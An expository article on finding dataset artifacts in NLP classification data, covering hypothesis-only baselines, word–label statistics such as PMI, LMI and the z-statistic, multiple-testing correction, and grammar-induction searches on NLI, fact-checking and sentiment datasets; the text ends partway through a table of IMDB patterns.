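# Finding dataset artifacts with word–label statistics, attribution scores and influence functions

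## What a dataset artifact is and how a search without a hypothesis works

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. It learns from labeled examples. The way people collect these examples sometimes leaves an accidental regularity in them, called a dataset artifact, such as a word that appears mostly under one label for reasons unrelated to the task. A classifier can then score well by relying on the artifact. A test set from the same source will contain it too, so the problem stays hidden until the classifier handles text from elsewhere.

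Much of the research on artifacts concerns natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model must answer "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" if neither holds.

### The hypothesis-only result

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) holds about 570,000 such pairs. To collect them, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*) used photo captions as premises and showed them to about 2,500 paid workers on the website Mechanical Turk. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

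The workers fell into habits, such as adding a negation because it was an easy way to write a false caption. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that a woman is "not" taking money for any of her sticks. Others wrote that "nobody" was doing something, or that the people in the photo were sleeping, which rules out almost any activity a photo can show. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) traces some of these habits to the instructions. The instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption, and "animal" and "outdoors" both became typical words of entailed hypotheses.

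To measure how much such habits reveal about the label, they trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, treating each one as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. Without the premise, the classifier should do no better than guessing, and always guessing the most common label would get 34.3 percent of the SNLI test set right. The classifier got 67.0 percent. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced a later dataset, MultiNLI, with 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. On its two test sets, the classifier got 53.9 and 52.3 percent, where guessing gets about 35. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten NLI datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* and beat guessing on a number of them.

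These scores show that the hypotheses contain clues to the label, but not what the clues are. The classifier could be using the word "not", a few dozen words, or thousands of very weak signals, and anyone who wants to repair the dataset has to find out which.

Replacing the workers with language models does not remove the problem. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral and did not filter the output. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers based on BERT, a neural network trained first on a large body of unlabelled text and then on a specific task. The classifiers reached 86 to 96 percent accuracy on the machine-written data, compared with 72 percent on SNLI. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's training set of about 134,000 pairs.

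Dataset builders still run the hypothesis-only check. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two large language models scored between 21 and 29 percent from the hypothesis alone, below the 33.3 percent expected from random guessing. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because another classifier might find clues that these two models did not use, and the check cannot detect any pattern that involves both sentences.

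### Artifacts, shortcuts and legitimate features

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) formally define a dataset artifact in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if a text $x$ has some feature and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ be the label. Let $D$ be the distribution that the collected examples come from, and $D^*$ the distribution that ideal data for the task would have. The feature is a dataset artifact if $f(x)$ and $y$ correlate in $D$ but not in $D^*$.

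Nobody can draw examples from $D^*$. The nearest substitute is to have experts carefully label the kind of text the model will have to handle. Calling something an artifact therefore requires a judgement about the task as well as a measurement of the data. For example, some film reviews on IMDB contain a rating such as "8/10". Pezeshkpour and colleagues count the rating as an artifact because they take the task to be inferring sentiment from prose. The rating would be a sound clue if the task were only to sort reviews into positive and negative.

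Examples that contribute to an artifact can still be labeled correctly. The sentence about the bamboo seller, for instance, really does contradict its premise. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the problem to the sample, which has too many contradictions of one kind, so deleting those examples works badly. If one deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word is left only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which creates a new artifact.

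A shortcut is an artifact that a trained model relies on, so the same artifact can be a shortcut for one model and not for another. A legitimate feature bears on the correct label, like "terrible" in a negative review. It correlates with the label in both $D$ and $D^*$.

### Three questions about any feature

Under these definitions, we need to establish whether a feature is associated with the label in the data, whether the model uses it, and whether using it is wrong. Some of these can be true when others are not.

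Counting is enough to establish whether a feature correlates with a label, but not whether it affects the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) demonstrates this with a toy grammar for sentences like "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" correlates with positive sentiment, although replacing it with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged. A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. If exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones negate their adjective, "delicious" occurs equally often under both labels, yet replacing it with "disappointing" always flips the sentiment.

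Models trained on the same data can differ in which features they use. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used MultiNLI to train BERT and RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that had longer training on more text. In one pattern they examined, the premise contains a word like "there" or "is" and the hypothesis contains "no" or "none". The odds of contradiction were 5.39 times as high with this pattern as without it. They then had a language model make counterfactual edits, which removed the pattern from examples but kept the correct label the same. BERT's probability for contradiction fell by 6.8 percentage points on average. RoBERTa's changed by less than 3 points, and the confidence interval included zero in all three training runs. The two models differed in the same way on two other contradiction patterns.

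The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, combines a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. It failed the test on both models, although Ravuru and Srivastava list an average drop of 7.4 points for it. The pattern occurs in only 1 percent of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to reach significance.

The hypothesis-only result raises the same issue on a larger scale, and researchers have disagreed about it. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that ordinary NLI models, which also receive the premise, rely heavily on the clues in the hypothesis. They split the SNLI test set into examples the hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. ESIM, a strong model of the time, scored 92.6 percent on the first group and 71.3 percent on the second. That gap fits their conclusion, but it would also appear if some examples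 were easier for any method.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested the conclusion more directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took 300 SNLI examples that a simple model or a hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model that used only the hypothesis would keep giving the old label. They grouped the edits by old and new label. RoBERTa gave the new label 76 to 90 percent of the time in five of the six groups, but only 42 percent of the time in the sixth, where a neutral pair became an entailment.

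In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced the premise with a random one, which almost always makes "neutral" the right answer, and counted how often a model dropped its earlier answer of entailment or contradiction. Models trained on MultiNLI dropped it in 47 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model, so they often kept an answer that the new premise did not support. Models trained on SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, changed their answer at least 97 percent of the time, even though part of the input predicts the label there too. The presence of strong clues in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much a model relies on them.

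The remaining question is whether using the feature is wrong. Pezeshkpour and colleagues ranked the words that most affected a classifier of hateful and offensive tweets, then set aside every word in a hate speech lexicon before looking for artifacts. Those words correlate with the label and the model uses them, but they are not artifacts, because the label is about hateful and offensive language.

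*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) sorts features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review is low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" in NLI is a harder case. If the premise says that a price differential compounds to a hefty sum, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts it only because of "not". The word is necessary here, although it is far from sufficient in general. A model should therefore take "not" into account, but it shouldn't predict contradiction from that word alone. If deleting "not" changes a model's prediction, that doesn't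 show the model is wrong, because the correct label may have changed too.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the much stricter view that every correlation between a single word and a label in a language-understanding task is spurious, because the meaning lies in how words combine. Even "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so on its own it should give no information about sentiment. They grant that the word is useful if the aim is only to classify film reviews accurately. The disagreement is mostly about what $D^*$ should be. "Amazing" is a legitimate feature if $D^*$ consists of ordinary film reviews, but not if it is a test of linguistic competence. Eisenstein objects that language almost never has the perfect balance required by the strict view, since nearly every word correlates with some label, and that we can identify the correlations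 that matter only if we know the task.

### Testing a suspicion and searching without one

The direct way to study a shortcut is to guess what it is and build a test for it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. They counted 2,158 examples in the MultiNLI training set that fit this rule and 261 that contradict it. They then generated HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs in which the rule is right half the time. For example, the rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it. Four models with good MultiNLI scores, including BERT, were nearly always right when the rule gives the correct answer, but mostly scored below 10 percent when it gives the wrong one, where chance is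 50 percent.

Even such a targeted test can also measure difficulties other than the one it targets. Joshi and colleagues found that a large RoBERTa model got 56.2 percent of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, but 93.6 percent of the non-entailed pairs with high word overlap in MultiNLI. HANS also requires understanding constructions, such as certain passives, that are rare in MultiNLI. The main limitation of a direct test, however, is that it can only confirm or refute a hypothesis somebody already has.

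A search without a hypothesis starts from the other end. The methods differ in their mathematics but share a procedure:

1. Give every unit a score. The unit may be a word in the vocabulary, a word in one particular input, or a whole training example.
2. Add up or average the scores over many examples, because a score from a single example may reflect only that example's oddities.
3. Rank the units by their totals.
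4. Inspect the top of the ranking and pick out whatever has no obvious business there. These are the candidate features.
5. Verify each candidate by changing it in test inputs and seeing whether the predictions change.

Scoring features with word–label statistics, such as pointwise mutual information, requires only the data, so by themselves these statistics show which features go with a label but not whether any model uses them. Attribution scores, influence functions, and training-feature attribution, which combines the first two, require a trained model and aim to show what that model uses. A person has to judge at the inspection step whether using a feature is wrong, because none of these methods can determine that.

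The search also depends on prior assumptions. Attribution explains predictions on particular inputs, so an artifact that affects none of those predictions will not show up in the ranking. Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who set out a version of this procedure, call choosing a useful set of inputs its biggest challenge and suggest deliberately collecting difficult examples. Doing that requires some prior idea of where the model goes wrong.

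The unit of scoring also limits what a search can find. Token-level features are single words or symbols, such as "not" or an exclamation mark, and a ranked list of words can show them. Abstract features are patterns across the input. For example, Gururangan and colleagues report that 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the other hypotheses. No particular word accounts for that difference, so a word list will not reveal it. Someone has to notice the pattern by reading examples, or propose it as a rule and count the examples that fit it.

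### Datasets in common use

Most experiments with these methods use one or more of six English datasets.

| Dataset | What it contains | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Photo captions paired with sentences by paid workers | Entailment, neutral, contradiction |
| MultiNLI | The same task across ten genres of speech and writing | Entailment, neutral, contradiction |
| HANS | Template-made sentence pairs with high word overlap, for testing models trained on MultiNLI | Entailment, non-entailment |
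| SST-2 | Short passages from film reviews | Positive, negative |
| IMDB | Full-length film reviews | Positive, negative |
| CivilComments | Online comments, with notes on which demographic groups they mention | Toxic, non-toxic |

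## Measuring which words go with which labels

The simplest way to search for artifacts requires no model: count how often each word occurs under each label, then rank the words by how uneven their counts are. Deciding what counts as uneven is hard because a word that occurs twice can easily fall under the same label both times by luck, while a very common word may lean only slightly toward one label and still give a classifier a useful clue. Researchers have mostly used three statistics to measure this unevenness, and they can rank the same two words in opposite orders.

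### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word $w$ and a label $l$ occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,l)=\log\frac{p(w,l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}=\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

In the second form, the numerator is the share of the word's occurrences that fall under the label, and the denominator is the label's share of the whole dataset. With three equally common labels, a word spread evenly across them has a PMI of 0 with each. A word that occurs under only one label has the highest possible PMI with that label, log 3, or about 1.10 in natural logarithms.

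A word that occurs once in the whole dataset also reaches that maximum, so a ranking by raw PMI puts misspellings and one-off names first. To prevent this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts before computing PMI for SNLI and MultiNLI. This barely changes the proportions for a word that occurs thousands of times, but it almost removes the measured association with a label for a word that occurs a dozen times.

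For entailment in SNLI, the five words with the highest PMI were "outdoors", "least", "instrument", "outside" (in 8.0 percent of entailed hypotheses) and "animal". For contradiction, they were "nobody" (in 0.1 percent of contradictions), "sleeping" (3.2 percent), "no" (1.2 percent), "tv" (0.4 percent) and "cat" (1.3 percent). "Cat" is probably on the list because many SNLI photos show dogs, and annotators changed the animal to write a contradiction. Words that add an unstated detail, such as "tall", "sad" and "first" (0.6 percent), are associated with neutral hypotheses.

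MultiNLI is less about photographs than SNLI, and the words that go with its labels are more abstract. "Some", "something" and "various" go with entailment, and "because" (4.1 percent) and "many" (2.2 percent) go with neutral. Negation is more common than in SNLI, with "no" occurring in 7.6 percent of contradictions and "never" in 5.0 percent.

These lists explain little of the 67 percent accuracy that a classifier reached on SNLI from the hypothesis alone. The five contradiction words cover at most 6.2 percent of contradictions, and that figure assumes no hypothesis contains two of them. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the workers had many different habits. Most of the clues must therefore lie in words less strongly associated with one label, or in patterns larger than a word.

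### Weighting by frequency

Fact-checking datasets have a similar problem. FEVER pairs claims with evidence, and a model must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims without the evidence. It got 61.7 percent right, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

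To find the cause, they ranked short phrases by local mutual information (LMI), which multiplies PMI by the joint frequency of phrase and label:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,l)=p(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Here $p(w,l)$ is the number of times the phrase occurs under the label, divided by the total number of phrase occurrences in the dataset. A rare phrase now scores low even if it is strongly associated with one label.

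The top two-word phrase for refuted claims was "did not", and 83 percent of its occurrences were in refuted claims. "Yet to", "does not", "refused to" and "failed to" came next. FEVER's annotators had created false claims by altering existing ones, and negating a claim was an easy way to do this.

"Yet to" is more strongly associated with refuted claims than "did not", with 90 percent of its occurrences in them, but it scores only half as high because it is rarer. Weighting by frequency can also promote phrases that are only weakly associated with a label. "To be" ranked eighth, above "unable to", although only half of its occurrences are in refuted claims, compared with 88 percent for "unable to". LMI also provides no cutoff for the ranking.

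### The z-statistic

Gardner and colleagues turned the question into a hypothesis test. Suppose a word carries no information about the label. Each of its $n$ occurrences then falls under a given label with some fixed probability $p_0$, which is 1/3 for SNLI. If $\hat p$ is the share actually observed, the z-statistic is

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

The denominator is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and $p_0$ due to chance alone. It shrinks as the word becomes more frequent, so a small difference from $p_0$ can produce a large z for a common word.

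In a dataset with three balanced labels, word A might occur 12 times, 10 of them in contradictions, while word B occurs 6,000 times, 3,000 of them in contradictions.

| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of occurrences in contradictions | 83% | 50% |
| PMI (natural logarithm) | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| PMI after adding 100 to each word–label count | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| LMI, as a multiple of word A's | 1 | 133 |
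| z-statistic | 3.7 | 27.4 |

PMI ranks A first because it depends only on the share, which is 83 percent for A and 50 percent for B. The z-statistic ranks B first, since it is $(0.833-0.333)/0.136 \approx 3.7$ for A and $(0.5-0.333)/0.0061 \approx 27$ for B. B's share is only a third as far above 0.333 as A's, but B occurs 500 times as often, which makes its standard error about 22 times smaller.

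Heavy smoothing also puts B first, but the result depends on the number added, and 100 is arbitrary. LMI favors common words even more strongly than z, because LMI grows in proportion to a word's frequency, while z grows only with its square root.

PMI estimates how strongly a word indicates a label when it appears, while z measures how sure we can be that the word indicates the label at all. If the pattern is real, a classifier can be fairly confident of the label when word A appears, but word A rarely appears.

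### Thirty thousand tests at once

A z of 3.7 would be strong evidence for a single word chosen in advance. But word A came from a search of the whole vocabulary, and in a large vocabulary some words will have lopsided label counts by chance.

A test at the 0.01 level wrongly flags 1 percent of uninformative words, so a vocabulary of 30,000 gives about 300 false alarms for each label. Gardner and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. An uninformative word then has only a 1 in 3 million chance of being flagged. The threshold for z rises from about 2.3 to about 5.0, which word B passes easily and word A does not.

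Word A's failure is reasonable. An uninformative word that occurs 12 times has an exact probability of about 1 in 1,800 of appearing in contradictions at least 10 times. If all 30,000 words occurred 12 times and none carried any information, about 16 of them would do as well as word A. The z-statistic gives a smaller probability, about 1 in 8,400, because it relies on an approximation that is poor for small counts.

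The corrected threshold makes rare words almost impossible to flag. With three balanced labels, a word that occurs 12 times falls just short even if all 12 occurrences are under one label. A word that occurs 100 times needs about 57 percent of its occurrences under one label, and a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36 percent, barely above the expected 33 percent.

In SNLI's vocabulary of about 28,000 words, this test flagged many more words than a PMI analysis would suggest. The words "for" and "to" had the highest z-statistics for the neutral label. Workers often made a hypothesis neutral by inventing a purpose, as in "to catch a stick". For entailment, "there" ranked first and "near" fifth.

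In a big enough dataset, almost any common word will pass the test even if its effect is small, so z has to be read alongside the share.

### The competency argument

The test also depends on the choice of $p_0$. Setting it to 1/3 assumes that a word should be spread evenly across the three labels. This is the strict view of Gardner and colleagues, who call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. If a word predicts the label anyway, this reflects how people chose their words when they made the dataset.

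They model those choices as rejection sampling. With two labels, suppose a writer thinks of a sentence that contains the word "amazing". In the unbiased case, half of such sentences are positive and half are negative. The writer keeps every positive one, but discards a negative one with probability $r$ and thinks of a new sentence. Among the sentences with "amazing" that end up in the dataset, the positive share is

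$$p(\text{positive}\mid w)=\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

With no bias the share is one half, and with $r=1$ the word appears only in positive sentences. Gardner and colleagues use this model of bias because it gives the same outcome as many known biases and is easy to analyze. They do not present it as a theory of how writers think.

More data of the same kind therefore does not help. As the dataset grows, the share stays at $1/(2-r)$ while the standard error shrinks, so even a slight bias eventually becomes significant. If a writer discards half of the unwanted sentences, the bias typically passes a threshold of 5 after about 220 occurrences of the word. If the writer discards only one in ten, it takes about 9,000. Consistent with this, a random sample of 24 percent of SNLI had far fewer flagged words than the full dataset, although the same workers wrote both.

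Hiring more writers helps if their biases differ, because the biases then partly cancel out. It does not remove the biases they share, such as those from reading the same instructions.

If the correlations come from workers writing the hypotheses, they should weaken when nobody writes them. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) collected three datasets by automatically pairing similar sentences from news or Wikipedia, or by pairing English sentences with machine translations of related foreign ones. Workers only labeled the pairs. On all three datasets, a hypothesis-only model did no better than the baseline of always choosing the most common label. On news data for which workers wrote the hypotheses in the usual way, the model scored 47.8 percent, compared with 38.1 percent for that baseline.

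This supports the account only weakly, because the training sets had between 2,700 and 6,700 pairs and the model also failed on one of the two datasets that workers had written. The automatic pairing also introduced a problem, since word overlap between the two sentences predicted the label much more strongly than in the written data. Models trained on the paired data did not generalize better, and Vania and colleagues concluded that having workers write hypotheses was still the best known option.

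### Objections to the assumption

The assumption is easiest to accept for NLI, where a hypothesis without its premise should settle little. It is harder to accept for sentiment. Eisenstein uses his toy grammar to work out what the required balance would involve for the topic of a sentence, its negation and its adjective:

- For the topic to carry no information, reviewers must like pizza no more than sushi.
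- For negation to carry none, positive and negative reviews must negate equally often.
- For the adjective to carry none, positive reviews must say "wasn't disappointing" as often as negative ones say "was disappointing".

The first condition is plausible, the second is less so, and nobody writes in the way the third requires. All three hold at once only if exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation. A larger grammar adds more conditions, and text can fail to meet them even if the people who collected it introduced no bias.

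Eisenstein also objects to treating all such correlations alike. A model that learned to associate "pizza" with praise would make mistakes in a city where reviewers dislike pizza, but "amazing" would become a sign of a bad review only if its meaning changed. A word's frequency varies a great deal between kinds of text, while its meaning is fairly stable. He therefore recommends focusing on words that correlate with the label but could be replaced without changing the correct label.

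Negation in NLI shows why counts alone cannot pick out such words. As Joshi and colleagues point out, "not" goes with contradiction both because workers liked to negate the premise and because negating a sentence can make it contradict another. PMI and z measure the sum of these two effects. One way to estimate the effect of the workers' habit is to look at text that wasn't written for a dataset. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words correlate with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. If that holds generally, the workers' habit accounts for most of the correlation in SNLI.

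Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, agree that any single word can mislead a model, but argue that combinations of words can too. In their example, a training set contains "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each of the four words occurs once under each label, so the set satisfies the competency assumption perfectly. A model can still memorize that "very good" is positive, and it will then misjudge "not very good". One could also balance pairs of words, then triples, but a dataset in which every combination is balanced contains nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes all the misleading patterns and keeps enough of the useful ones.

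Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that fully balanced data would be desirable. Most text leaves much of its context unstated, so readers constantly rely on what is usually true, for example that people are happy to receive a gift. A model trained on fully balanced data could not learn such defaults. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where they want models to have no default.

One of their tests lends some support to the strict view. They gave a RoBERTa model trained on SST-2 the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which does not reveal whether the writer liked the movie. The model classified it as positive with 99.99 percent confidence. Three methods for scoring each word's contribution all placed "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. This is only one example, but a word that is a good clue in most reviews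 seems to have made the model too confident here.

A feature with a significant z is only a candidate artifact. Gardner and colleagues found some that were not artifacts when they applied their test to a grammatical task, deciding whether a phrase such as "with forks" or "with meatballs" belongs to the verb or the noun in "We ate spaghetti with ...". When the verb is "have" and the phrase begins with "of", the phrase almost always belongs to the noun. They do not count this as an artifact, because English has hardly any constructions in which such a phrase would belong to "have".

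### Checking new datasets

Whatever the right baseline is, these statistics are cheap to compute, and dataset builders have adopted them as a routine check.

Mahendra, Aji and colleagues (2021) used PMI to compare two groups of people who wrote their Indonesian NLI dataset, *IndoNLI*. One part was written by 27 computer science students, and the other by five of the researchers, who were instructed to cover a wide range of linguistic phenomena. Contradictions contained 80 percent of the 2,905 occurrences of "tidak" ("not") in the students' part and 62 percent of the 329 in the researchers' part. The PMI between "tidak" and contradiction was 1.24 for the students and 0.84 for the researchers. These values fit base-2 logarithms, so they are not comparable with those in the worked example above. The three words with the highest PMI for contradiction were all negation words in the students' part,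 compared with only one of the top three in the researchers' part.

The z-statistic would have been misleading for this comparison. It is about 53 for the students and 11 for the experts, but roughly half of that gap is only because the word occurs more often in the students' part. Shares and PMI are better for comparing datasets of different sizes, as long as smoothing does not distort the smaller one.

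Results from a hypothesis-only model point in the same direction, with 59.8 percent accuracy on the students' test set and 46.0 percent on the experts'. But Mahendra and colleagues note that the model was trained only on the students' writing, so it could not have learned any habits peculiar to the experts. The word counts do not have this problem, because they were computed separately for each part.

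In *CKBP v2*, Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) applied the z-statistic to a test set of about 5,000 statements of everyday knowledge, each marked plausible or implausible. Only about 22 percent of the statements are plausible, so they set $p_0$ to each label's actual share instead of assuming an even split. They left out words that occur fewer than 20 times and used the Bonferroni correction. The test flagged 83 of 3,852 words, and the researchers concluded that artifacts did little harm to the dataset.

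The number is low partly because of the size and balance of the data. Because 78 percent of the statements are implausible, a word would have to occur about 75 times before even a perfect association with "implausible" could pass the threshold. A dataset of this size can contain many artifacts that the test cannot detect.

Builders of fact-checking datasets have mostly used mutual information, because FEVER's problems were found that way. The claims in *FaVIQ* (2021) come from questions people asked to learn something, and these claims have local mutual information (LMI) scores well below those in FEVER. *AmbiFC* (2021), which also starts from real questions, calculates LMI only for two-word phrases that occur more than 50 times. Models that saw only its claims reached 62.2 percent accuracy, compared with 60.5 percent for always choosing the most common label.

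*FEVEROUS* (2021) used a version of PMI rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. It found no strong link between the words of a claim and the verdict, and a model given only the claim beat always guessing the most common verdict by just 2 percentage points. The formula works for any feature that is either present or absent, and the paper also applied it to features other than words. Evidence that was the first element on its page had a score of 0.14 with the verdict "supported".

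Researchers can also use the z-statistic to check whether an attempt to fix a dataset worked. Gardner and colleagues examined two datasets in which people had made small edits to existing examples and relabeled them. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, many words were associated with "yes" before the edits. Afterward, almost all of them were within the range expected by chance. The edits made no visible difference in IMDB.

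A possible mathematical explanation is how often the edits change the label. If an edit changes the label half the time, regardless of the words in the text, each word ends up appearing equally often under both labels. For a typical word in BoolQ, the edits changed the label 43 percent of the time. In IMDB they always changed it, which reverses a word's association with a label without removing it.

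### What the counts leave open

Word counts alone do not show which words a model relies on, since Ravuru and Srivastava found that models trained on the same data can differ. Gardner and colleagues made a first attempt to connect the counts with a model's behavior. For each SNLI label, they took the 50 words with the highest z-statistics and the 50 with the lowest, among words that occur at least 20 times. They then gave a trained ALBERT model one word at a time, with nothing else in the premise or hypothesis. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference for a RoBERTa model was only 2.2 points.

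Words with high z-statistics therefore do tend to sway a model. But these are averages over 50 words, so they do not show that the model uses any particular one. Single-word inputs are also very unlike what a model normally receives, and it might ignore the same word in a full sentence.

The results on FEVER are another reason for caution. Schuster and colleagues built a test set of 956 pairs in which every phrase occurs equally often in supported and refuted claims, so phrase counts cannot predict the label. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2 percent on ordinary FEVER pairs to 58.3 percent on the new ones, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. They then gave some training examples more weight to even out the counts, which reduced the share of "did not" occurrences found in refuted claims from 83 to 35 percent. A model trained on the reweighted data scored 61.6 percent on the new pairs,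 recovering only 3.3 of the 27.9 points lost. The rest of the drop must come from patterns that the phrase counts missed, or from the new pairs being harder for other reasons.

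## Searching for patterns larger than a single word

Single-word counts ignore how words combine. In SNLI, a hypothesis about a woman is hardly more likely than any other to be a contradiction, but it usually is one if the premise has "man" in the same place. Single-word counts also miss abstract features, such as a text's length or layout, or how many words two texts share.

Counting longer patterns in the same way becomes unmanageable. A vocabulary of 20,000 words has 400 million ordered pairs and 8 trillion triples. If the words need not be adjacent and can come from either sentence, a single NLI example with 22 different words contains more than 4 million combinations. Most combinations are also too rare to test. With a Bonferroni correction for 400 million tests, the threshold for z rises from about 5.0 to about 6.6. In a dataset with three balanced labels, a pair would have to occur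 at least 22 times to reach this threshold, even if it always appeared under the same label, compared with 13 times for a single word. A practical search therefore has to cover a much smaller family of patterns.

### Adjacent word pairs

Of the ways to limit the search, counting only adjacent words takes the least computation. *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (2019) did this for pairs that occur more than 200 times in SNLI and found that "nobody is" favored contradiction by 222 to 1. Fewer pairs favored entailment, perhaps because a worker can write an entailed sentence by leaving out details, which adds no telltale words.

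Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, started from local mutual information (LMI), the frequency-weighted score that had exposed "did not" in FEVER. The input is SNLI's training examples with their labels, and the output is a ranked list of pairs for each label. Plain LMI put "in the" first for contradiction, although only 42 percent of its 33,127 occurrences are in contradictions. Jaimes therefore replaced the frequency with its logarithm:

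$$\text{LF-LMI}(w,l)=\log \mathrm{count}(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

"In the" occurs in contradictions almost eight times as often as "nobody is", but the logarithm of its count is only about 1.3 times as large. "Nobody is" now ranks first with a score of 8.26, while "in the" would score about 2.2. All of the top 15 pairs have at least 83 percent of their occurrences in contradictions, whereas five of the top 15 by plain LMI have less than half.

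The new list is cleaner but adds little to the single-word results. Eleven of the 15 pairs include "nobody", "no", "sleeping", "tv" or "cat", the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found with PMI. The other four are "at home", "swimming in", "in bed" and "is asleep". Pairs help more with the neutral label, where "waiting for" and "practicing for" make the habit of inventing a purpose easier to recognize.

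Like plain LMI, the new score has no cutoff. One simple way to tell real patterns from luck is to repeat the count on data not used for the ranking. *Fool Me Twice* (2021) did this for FEVER and for the fact-checking dataset it introduces, which was collected through a game. In FEVER, many of the top pairs for refuted claims, including "did not" and "is only", were also strong on the development data. In the new dataset, no pair was highly predictive on both the ranking data and the development data.

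Jaimes also tested a small ELECTRA model, a relative of BERT, on 468 SNLI validation examples containing top-ranked pairs. A language model rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. ELECTRA got both the original and rewritten versions right in 63.5 percent of cases. The test had no comparison group of hypotheses without such pairs, so it is unclear how many of the errors the pairs caused.

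Adjacent pairs can't capture words that are further apart, or any relation between the hypothesis and its premise.

### Learning a grammar from the dataset

In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) use the data to determine which groups of words to count. They first learn a grammar from the texts without using the labels. The grammar is a set of rules, each with a probability, that expand abstract symbols into other symbols and finally into words. The expansions that produce a sentence form a tree, whose probability is the product of its rules' probabilities. Training adjusts the rules to make the dataset's sentences as probable as possible.

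For tasks with two texts, a single tree generates both. Each leaf is a pair of words, such as man/woman, or a word that appears in only one of the texts. In NLI, ε/tall means the hypothesis adds "tall".

The search then has four steps:

1. Find the most probable tree for each training example.
2. Treat every subtree that ends in words as a feature that is either present or absent.
3. Rank these features by their mutual information with the label.
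4. Group the top features by the symbol at their root and the label they mostly go with, and read the groups.

Each node of a tree has only one complete subtree, so the number of candidates is roughly the number of words in the data instead of millions per example. For a feature $Z$ and label $Y$, the mutual information is

$$I(Z;Y)=\sum_{z\in\{0,1\}}\sum_{y}p(z,y)\log\frac{p(z,y)}{p(z)\,p(y)}$$

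LMI is essentially the term of this sum for one label and the feature's presence. The full sum also includes information about the label from the feature's absence.

Friedman and colleagues applied the method to IMDB, SNLI, SUBJ and QQP. SUBJ contains sentences labeled subjective or objective, and QQP contains pairs of Quora questions labeled as paraphrases or not.

| Dataset | Pattern | Training examples | Share with the majority label |
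|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | High ratings, such as "8/10" | 486 | 98.8% positive |
| IMDB | Certain names, such as Steven Seagal and Uwe Boll | 174 | 95.5% negative |
| IMDB | Running times, such as "90 minutes" | 1,412 | 76.7% negative |
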